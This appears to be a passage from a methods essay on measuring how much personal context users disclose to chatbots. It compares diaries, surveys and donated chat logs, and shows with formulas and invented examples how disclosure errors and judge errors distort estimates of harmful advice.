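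Researchers can test whether the question about omitted facts changes what people disclose by leaving it off half the participants' forms. Both groups would paste in their messages. If the people who get the question mention their debts more often by the fourth week, the question has probably changed their behaviour. Comparing the first week with the last in a single group would be less reliable, because people also learn from the chatbot. In the study by Cao and colleagues, 18 of the 25 patients said that models had helped them describe their symptoms to doctors more clearly, and they may have used the same descriptions in later prompts.

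Payment can also change behaviour. Cao and colleagues paid $1.50 for each entry that reported a consultation and nothing for "No consultation today". Participants reported a consultation on 84% of the possible days (587 of 700). They were ill and had appointments coming up, so frequent use is plausible, but some may have asked a question to have something to report. Paying the same amount for every completed form would avoid this.

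### What diet research says about diaries

Nutrition researchers have tested diaries more thoroughly than anyone else, because they can compare what people write down with a laboratory measure of the energy their bodies use. According to *Validity of Dietary Assessment Methods*, a review of such comparisons, most studies of food records found that people significantly under-reported their energy intake, by 11% to 41%, and only one found significant over-reporting. People also under-report before weeks of recording could tire them. In a French survey described in *Design and methodology of a continuous national dietary and nutrition survey*, 33.8% of adults under-reported in a three-day diary.

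One possible explanation is that people leave food out of the diary, and another is that they eat differently while keeping it. *Brazilian pregnant and lactating women do not change their food intake* mentions both, and cites research in which under-reporters' records contained proportionally less sugar, alcohol and saturated fat, and more protein and fibre. We would expect this pattern if people wanted to look as though they ate well. Similarly, a driver could record a sensible question about savings and leave out the one about winning back gambling losses.

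A review cited in *Comparison of food consumption and nutrient intake* found that neither records made at the time nor later recall was consistently more accurate. Ravelli and Schoeller (2020) report in *Traditional Self-Reported Dietary Instruments Are Prone to Inaccuracies* that recall interviews, diaries and questionnaires agree strongly with one another, yet all show systematic errors when checked against biological measures. So if a survey and a diary both found that 60% of people mention their card debt, their agreement would not prove the figure correct.

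Disclosure diaries have one advantage over food diaries because people can paste in the messages they typed. Unless they edit the text, they can't forget or improve the facts in it. But a pasted message can't confirm their account of what they left out, and they can still omit a whole conversation.

### Few people, many entries

Keeping a diary is tedious, and many people stop. Cao and colleagues began with 42 patients. Seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded another ten because their entries were consistently too short or irrelevant, so the results omit 40% of the original group. Sleeper and colleagues sent instructions to 30 people, of whom 19 completed at least one nightly survey and 16 finished the study. Participants in the study by Jin and colleagues left at least 40% of messages and replies without a note, even in ten-minute tasks.

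Short entries could bias a disclosure rate upwards. Suppose 100 people with card debt ask about investing, and 60 mention the debt while 40 don't. The pasted messages show all 60 disclosures. If tired participants report only half of the omissions, and researchers learn who has a debt only from the entries, the rate appears to be 60 out of 80, or 75%, instead of 60%. Researchers can prevent this error by asking everyone separately which facts are true of them. Sleeper and colleagues gave participants an extra question if they reported posting nothing that day, so that a blank report wouldn't save effort.

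A large number of entries can also make a study look more precise than it is. One person's entries tend to resemble each other, since someone who keeps their debts private on Monday will probably do so on Thursday. A standard formula converts the total into an equivalent number of independent entries:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

*N* is the number of entries, *m* is the average per person, and *r* is the correlation between entries by the same person. With 587 entries from 25 people, *m* is about 23.5. If *r* were 0.3, the 587 entries would give about as much information as 76 independent ones, and the margin of error on a rate of 50% would be 11 percentage points instead of 4. Recruiting more people would reduce the margin of error far more than extending the diary by another month.

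The people who agree to take part are also unusual. Of the 25 patients, 21 were women, 24 had a university degree, and the average age was 25. Pyo and colleagues studied mostly graduate students and technical professionals. Vecchione and colleagues excluded anyone in acute distress, which protected participants but left out some of the users for whom bad advice is most dangerous.

### A form for recording disclosure

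The form below would take a few minutes to complete. It is filled in with invented answers for an evening when the driver has asked about the $500.

| Question | The driver's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Paste the first message you sent, without changing it. | "should i put 500 in stocks or just leave it in checking" |
| 2. What does it tell the chatbot about you? | That I have $500 spare |
| 3. Did you think of mentioning anything else, but leave it out? | My credit card |
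| 4. Why did you leave it out? | Embarrassing, and I know I should be paying it off |
| 5. Looking back, what else about you could affect the advice? | My pay changes every month |
| 6. Would you have told the chatbot about these things if it had asked? | Yes, roughly |

Question 3 comes before question 5 because the driver might otherwise realise that their irregular pay was relevant and then believe they had thought of it at the time. This order helps researchers distinguish facts that people withhold from facts that never occur to them. Question 2 helps researchers recognise hints, such as a phrase that the driver meant as a reference to unstable income.

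Question 4 could offer a few reasons to tick and space for the person's own words. Several of the reasons could come from the students Nezhad and colleagues observed. Eight of the ten considered whether a detail was relevant to the task, and others mentioned how sensitive it was, whose information it was, or how much effort it would take to remove. The list should also include "I thought the chatbot already knew", since some people in Pyo and colleagues' study relied on a model's familiarity with them.

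The answer to question 6 is still a prediction. People should find it easier to judge because it is about a conversation that has just taken place, but they may say "yes" to appear cooperative.

### From an entry to a test case

The evaluation prompt is the driver's message, word for word. The diary entry supplies only part of the user profile, because the driver can't list facts they don't realise are relevant. Researchers can fill the gaps with a longer questionnaire at the end of the study, when it can't affect anyone's messages. They should ask about the driver's circumstances on the date of the entry. A financial adviser could then mark which facts were relevant, whether or not the driver had listed them.

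| Fact in the user profile | Source | Status in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $500 to spare | Message | Disclosed |
| $3,500 card debt at 22% interest | Entry and final questionnaire | Withheld out of embarrassment |
| About $18,000 a year from irregular gig work | Entry and final questionnaire | Not thought of at the time |
| No other savings | Final questionnaire | Never listed by the driver |

The model receives only the message, while a context-aware judge also receives the profile. From the profile, the judge can see that putting the $500 towards the card would save the driver about $110 in interest over a year. If the model asks about debts, the evaluator can use question 6 to write a suitably vague answer, such as "about 3 and a half grand on a card".

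With entries from enough people, researchers can calculate a disclosure rate from the same records. Suppose 200 participants with card debt each submit one entry about saving or investing. If 100 mentioned the debt, 60 withheld it and 40 never thought of it, the rate is 50%. Researchers can use the other two figures to work out what might raise it. A promise of confidentiality could persuade some of the 60 to mention the debt, but it wouldn't help the 40, who need the chatbot to ask.

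## Comparing the methods and correcting their errors

A diary study can show whether the delivery driver withheld a debt or never thought of it, but finding 200 people with card debt who will keep a diary is slow and expensive. A questionnaire could reach the same number within days. Whether the diary is worth the money depends on the errors each method makes and how much those errors change the evaluation's result.

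### Surveys, logs and diaries side by side

*TED-On* (2019), a framework for research that uses digital records, separates errors of measurement from errors of representation. If a classifier misses a debt, that is a measurement error. If people who value their privacy refuse to donate their logs, that is a representation error, however well the classifier works. The table covers measurement under "main errors" and representation under "sample".

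| | Survey | Conversation logs | Diary study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What people say they would tell a chatbot | What people typed | What people typed, and what they noticed leaving out |
| Main errors | Poor memory, imagined situations, wanting to look sensible, unfulfilled intentions | No record of omitted facts, classifier mistakes | Missed entries, changed behaviour |
| Sample | Hundreds or thousands, often from paid panels | Millions of anonymous messages, or hundreds of donors | Usually tens of people |
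| Payment per person | About £0.45 for three minutes | About $5 to $16 | Up to $42 for four weeks |
| Privacy risk | Low if anonymous | High, often covering years | High, but for a shorter period |
| Right facts? | Only those on the list | Yes, for facts users mention | Yes, including some they omit |
| Right rates? | Not without correction | Only with user profiles from elsewhere | Yes, but imprecisely |
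| Right form? | No, unless people write a message | Yes | Yes, if people paste the message |

The survey price comes from Yang and colleagues, who paid TikTok users £0.45 to answer questions and then $5 to $16 for their viewing records, depending on how much they shared. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers paid 36 undergraduates $10 each for a full chat history. The diary figure is what a patient in Cao and colleagues' study could earn by reporting a consultation every day. These payments exclude staff time, secure storage and message labelling, which add much more to the cost of a log study than to that of a questionnaire.

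Donation also loses many participants. Yang and colleagues invited all 1,590 of their survey participants to donate and obtained 107 usable records. Sehgal and colleagues, in their study of AI use in paid research, drew on an earlier project in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people had donated their ChatGPT histories. When asked for a further set of records, 425 of those 767 agreed, and they had used ChatGPT about as much as the rest. That is reassuring about the later request, but it can't show whether the 2,117 people who never donated a history write to chatbots in the same way as the donors do.

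Researchers can reduce the privacy risk of logs by collecting less. Cheng and colleagues built a tool that sent participants' messages to Google's Gemini for labelling and gave the participants a file containing only the labels, dates and totals. Participants could inspect this file before deciding whether to share it. The same approach would work for an evaluator who wants a disclosure rate, since that requires little more than a "yes" or "no" for each fact. However, Google would still process the text, and the evaluator would not get messages to use as prompts.

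### How a disclosure error reaches the score

An evaluator who knows how often a user discloses each combination of facts can calculate the average score that the user's messages would receive:

expected score for user *u* = Σ P(*d* | *u*) × S(*u*, *d*)

A disclosure set, *d*, is the exact combination of facts in a prompt. P(*d* | *u*) is the probability that user *u* writes a message with that combination, and S(*u*, *d*) is the average score of the replies to it, judged with the user's full profile in view. The sum runs over every possible combination. The driver's card debt and irregular income give four: neither fact, only the debt, only the income, or both.

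Surveys, logs and diaries are ways of estimating P. The model and the judge determine S. A mistake about disclosure therefore matters only to the extent that scores differ between combinations.

In the results of Kempermann and colleagues, this difference was modest. Rounded to whole numbers, replies to highly vulnerable users scored 3 when the prompt contained no personal facts and 4 when it contained five. Suppose a survey suggests that 80% of these users would disclose all five facts and the rest none, when only 30% actually do:

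score based on the survey = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8

true score = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3

The survey was wrong by 50 percentage points, but this changed the score by only half a point. Confusing a group that always discloses with one that never does would change it by one point. When the judge rated replies to bare questions without seeing the profile, the score rose from 3 to 5, a much larger error. An evaluator using these questions should therefore give the judge full profiles before paying for better data on disclosure.

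The result is very different when one fact decides whether the advice is safe. Suppose, in an invented case, that a model gives harmful advice in 40% of replies if the user leaves out a heart condition and in 2% if the user mentions it. If 90% of users with the condition mention it, the rate of harm is:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

If only 50% mention it, the rate is:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%

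An evaluator who relied on a survey that put the disclosure rate at 90% when the true rate was 50% would report little more than a quarter of the actual harm. Each percentage point of error in the disclosure rate changes the harm estimate by 0.38 points.

Real evaluations probably contain some questions for which disclosure matters a lot and others for which it matters little. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that fitness conversations looked among the safest when judged without context but were among the riskiest when judged with it. Averaging scores across all topics could hide a few questions for which disclosure matters enormously.

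### When the people most at risk disclose least

So far the calculation has treated everyone with the heart condition alike. Suppose instead that half have a mild form and half a severe one. If they leave it out, 5% of replies are harmful to the mild group and 75% to the severe group, which still averages 40%. If they mention it, 2% are harmful to either group. In each row below, half of all users disclose the condition:

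| Who discloses | Harm, mild group | Harm, severe group | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of each group | 3.5% | 38.5% | 21% |
| 80% of mild, 20% of severe | 2.6% | 60.4% | 31.5% |
| 20% of mild, 80% of severe | 4.4% | 16.6% | 10.5% |

Even if a survey gets the overall disclosure rate of 50% exactly right, the evaluator's estimate of harm could be off by 10.5 points in either direction. If the survey also overstates disclosure, the errors add up. A stated rate of 90% for both groups implies 5.8% harm. That is about 15 points too low if half of each group discloses, and about 26 points too low if the severe group discloses least, because most omissions then occur in the group where they cause the most harm.

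Research on what patients tell clinicians gives some reason to expect this pattern. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 US adults in two online samples. In the sample of adults of all ages, 81% had at some time avoided telling a clinician at least one of seven things, such as not taking a medicine as instructed, compared with 61% in the sample of people aged 50 and over. People in worse health were slightly more likely to have withheld something, but they probably also see clinicians more often and so have more occasions to do it. Their disclosure rate on any one visit may therefore be no lower. The most common reason for withholding was not wanting to be judged or lectured, and that worry may be weaker with a chatbot.

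Evidence from ChatGPT points the other way. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked the conversations of 766 people to their answers on a standard depression questionnaire. In the conversations labelled for disclosure, the 195 people with at least moderate symptoms disclosed more than everyone else and sought support more often (in 11.3% of conversations, against 5.3%). But people with more symptoms also have more to disclose, so someone who is depressed could leave it out of most questions where it matters and still reveal more than someone who is well. All 766 had also been willing to donate their histories, and the researchers had not checked the accuracy of the language model that assigned the labels.

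Neither result settles whether vulnerable users disclose less when a fact is relevant. Evaluators should estimate disclosure separately for each level of vulnerability or, if they can't, calculate the result both ways, as in the table.

### Testing a range of disclosure rates

An evaluator can learn something useful without knowing the exact disclosure rate. P and S are separate in the formula, so the evaluator can test a model once on each version of a prompt, then calculate the result for any disclosure rate.

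Take the model from the heart-condition case and call it model A. Model B is less good at using the fact but more cautious without it, so its advice is harmful in 8% of replies when the user mentions the condition and 25% when the user doesn't:

| Disclosure rate | Harm, model A | Harm, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 21.0% | 16.5% |
| 70% | 13.4% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 5.8% | 9.7% |

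Model A is safer than model B only if more than about 71% of users mention the condition, so a survey that overstates disclosure could lead someone to choose the wrong model. Without good evidence about disclosure, the evaluator could report that model A's rate of harm is between 13.4% and 28.6% if between 30% and 70% of users disclose. These bounds depend on the disclosure range the evaluator chose, so they are not a confidence interval, and adding participants or test runs won't correct a badly chosen range.

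The bounds are wider when facts matter only in combination. In the earlier example of card debt and irregular income, anywhere from 10% to 50% of people could have mentioned both. If a model's advice is harmful in 2% of replies when the prompt contains both facts and in 40% otherwise, the overall rate of harm is between 21% and 36.2%, even though the evaluator knows exactly how often people mention each fact.

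The number of prompts also grows quickly with each added fact. Five facts have 32 possible combinations, and the 14 context factors in the study by Kempermann and colleagues have 16,384. It makes sense to vary only the facts that could change the advice, and to include some partial combinations, because testing only the prompts with none or all of the facts would miss a case in which one extra fact makes the reply worse.

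### Correcting survey answers

Researchers can do better than a range if they have survey answers and logs from the same people. They can then see how often the answers are wrong and use that to correct a larger survey:

*p* = (*s* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here *p* is the corrected disclosure rate and *s* is the share of survey respondents who say they would mention the fact. Sensitivity is the share who say "yes" among people who did mention it. Specificity is the share who say "no" among people who left it out. Everyone counted must have had the fact to disclose.

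Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways of getting a "yes". Some come from people who disclosed and say so, and the rest from people who did not disclose but say they would:

*s* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving this for *p* gives the correction.

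Suppose 400 people with card debt complete a questionnaire and then donate logs in which they had already asked a chatbot about saving or investing. Researchers compare each answer with the person's opening message:

| | Mentioned the debt | Left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would mention it | 180 | 100 |
| Said they would not | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 180 / 200, or 90%, and specificity is 100 / 200, or 50%. In a separate survey of 1,000 people with card debt, 70% say they would mention it. The corrected rate is:

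*p* = (0.70 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 50%

If mentioning the debt had the same effect on model A as mentioning the heart condition, the correction would raise the estimated harm from 13.4% to 21%.

The correction also makes the uncertainty much larger. The margin of error is about 3 points on the original 70%, but about 12 points on the corrected 50%, by Edwards and colleagues' variance formula. That puts the rate of harm between about 16% and 26%. Surveying more people would hardly help, because sensitivity and specificity would still be estimated from only 400 people. Even with an unlimited number in the main survey, the margin would be about 10 points.

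### Published designs for checking answers

Health researchers have run many studies of this kind. *Validation studies for population-based intervention coverage indicators* (Munos, Blanc and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard design for testing whether people accurately report the care they received. Researchers observe the care or find a record of it, let some time pass, ask the same people the usual survey questions, and compare their answers with what was observed or recorded. They need about 200 to 400 people who received the care and a similar number who didn't to estimate sensitivity and specificity to within 5 or 6 percentage points.

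Munos and colleagues also recommend checking who needed the treatment. The equivalent for disclosure is checking who had a debt. A log can't show whether people who never mentioned a debt had one, and someone who hides a debt from a chatbot might hide it from a questionnaire too. A credit report would show who had a debt, but asking for one would cost money and probably drive away many participants.

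Several chatbot studies have collected some of the necessary data. Cheng and colleagues rightly had people report their habits before seeing an analysis of their own messages, because reading old messages would improve their memory of them. Karnam and colleagues surveyed their donors about how often they used chatbots and for what. Sehgal and colleagues, in their study of paid research, collected survey answers and logs from different people. If they had also put their direct question to the 408 people who donated logs, they could have calculated how often people who had used AI denied it. None of these studies reports sensitivity and specificity for disclosing a particular fact, so an evaluator who wants to correct a survey today would have to collect that data.

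The formula also treats the logs as correct, although classifiers make mistakes. *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) describes a method that estimates the errors in both sources. It requires several related facts, each measured in both ways, such as income from full-time, part-time and other jobs recorded in a survey and in an official register. For disclosure, reading a few hundred messages by hand would be simpler and would probably remove most of the classifier's mistakes.

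### When the correction fails

The formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is zero. In that case, people who mentioned the debt would be just as likely to say "yes" as people who left it out, so the survey would contain no information about disclosure.

Stanton, Rawlins and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, found a case very close to this in a study of maternal and newborn care in Mozambique. Women reported whether their baby had been dried and wrapped in a towel after birth. Sensitivity was 0.59 and specificity 0.43, so 59% of women whose babies were wrapped said so, and so did 57% of those whose babies were not. The survey total was still 92% of the true figure because the errors happened to cancel out. Correcting it would have meant dividing by 0.02, the difference between those two rates, so a change of one percentage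 point in the survey result would have moved the answer by 50 points. An evaluator could also get a good disclosure rate from a survey whose individual answers are almost worthless, and couldn't know this without checking them against records.

The formula can also give impossible results. With a specificity of 50%, at least half of respondents should say "yes" even if nobody discloses. If only 45% do, the corrected rate is −12.5%. In a small sample, this may be due to chance, but a result far below zero or above 100% suggests that the error rates don't apply to the people in the survey.

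Correcting the rate for rarely disclosed facts requires an especially good estimate of specificity. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction reduces the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with almost no infections or with several times the estimated rate. Most of that uncertainty arises because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Researchers correcting the rate for something few people tell a chatbot, such as gambling losses, would similarly need records from many people who had such losses and kept quiet about them.

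Error rates from one group can be badly wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used the same correction to compare two models' accuracy when an LLM judge marks their answers. On biology questions, the judge was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying a single set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. Evaluators could make the same mistake if they calculated error rates by checking the answers of comfortable, well-educated donors, then used those rates to correct the answers of people in financial trouble, who may be more ashamed of their debts.

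Researchers also cannot assume that error rates for one fact apply to another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2013) compared women's survey answers with their health records in rural China and found that reports of caesarean sections and measles vaccinations were among the most accurate. They suggest that people report distinctive experiences more accurately.

The answers and the records must also use the same unit. If researchers measure sensitivity by whether people *ever* told a chatbot about a debt, they can't use it to correct a rate for opening messages. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a test of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge's known sensitivity, about 20%, was for recognising patterns of error, but the rate to be corrected counted individual turns, so the corrected figures could give only a rough idea of how many errors the judge had missed.

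Evaluators of AI advice also have to deal with a judge's mistakes. Even with perfect disclosure rates, the result is wrong if the judge misses dangerous replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the correction for this purpose. Here, sensitivity and specificity describe how often the judge agrees with people who have marked the same replies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella carried out half of this check. One of them read a sample of conversations and found a specific failure in all 128 that the judge had rated high-risk. This suggests few false alarms, but doesn't show how many dangerous replies the judge missed.

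As with diaries, margins of error should reflect the number of people in the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a classifier's count of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers. The equivalent for chat logs is to resample users, keeping each user's chats together.

### Which method for which purpose

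A survey is usually enough for early exploration. To find out whether disclosure matters for a set of questions, an evaluator can ask people which facts are true of them and which they would mention, then test prompts with none, some and all of those facts. If the scores hardly differ, better data on disclosure wouldn't change the result. If they differ a lot for certain questions, the evaluator knows where to spend money on logs or diaries. The evaluator should not present the survey rates in the final result as though they described how real users behave.

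Estimating how often harm occurs is much more demanding, because the prompts have to represent the people who use the chatbot. The best source is a random sample of opening messages, each paired with a profile of its writer from a questionnaire or diary. With one message per person, about 700 people would give a margin of error of 3 points on a harm rate of 21%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have come closest to this design, rating 15,555 real health conversations and classing 20.6% to 26.3% of them as high-risk, depending on the country. Giving the judge what it could learn from each user's earlier chats raised these figures by 13 to 17 points. An evaluator would still have to replay the messages to test a current model. Someone who can't get chat logs linked to user profiles could use corrected survey rates and report the result for a range around them.

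Stress tests, by contrast, look for rare cases in which a model does serious damage, so the prompts need not be typical. If one in 2,000 people who ask about losing weight is recovering from an eating disorder, a random sample of 2,000 messages will contain about one such person. It is more efficient to have clinicians write a hundred such cases, leaving the disorder out of some prompts and only hinting at it in others, and test the model on them. A survey of what most users would disclose is of little help here.

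Evaluators should report the result of a stress test as a share of the test cases, because the test doesn't measure how often such messages arrive. To estimate the effect on all users, they need a separate figure for how common the situation is. If 40% of replies to a certain kind of message are harmful and one message in 1,000 is of that kind, the model gives about 400 such harmful replies per million messages. Even if a model gives no harmful advice in 300 independent replies, the true rate of harm in cases like those could still be as high as 1%.
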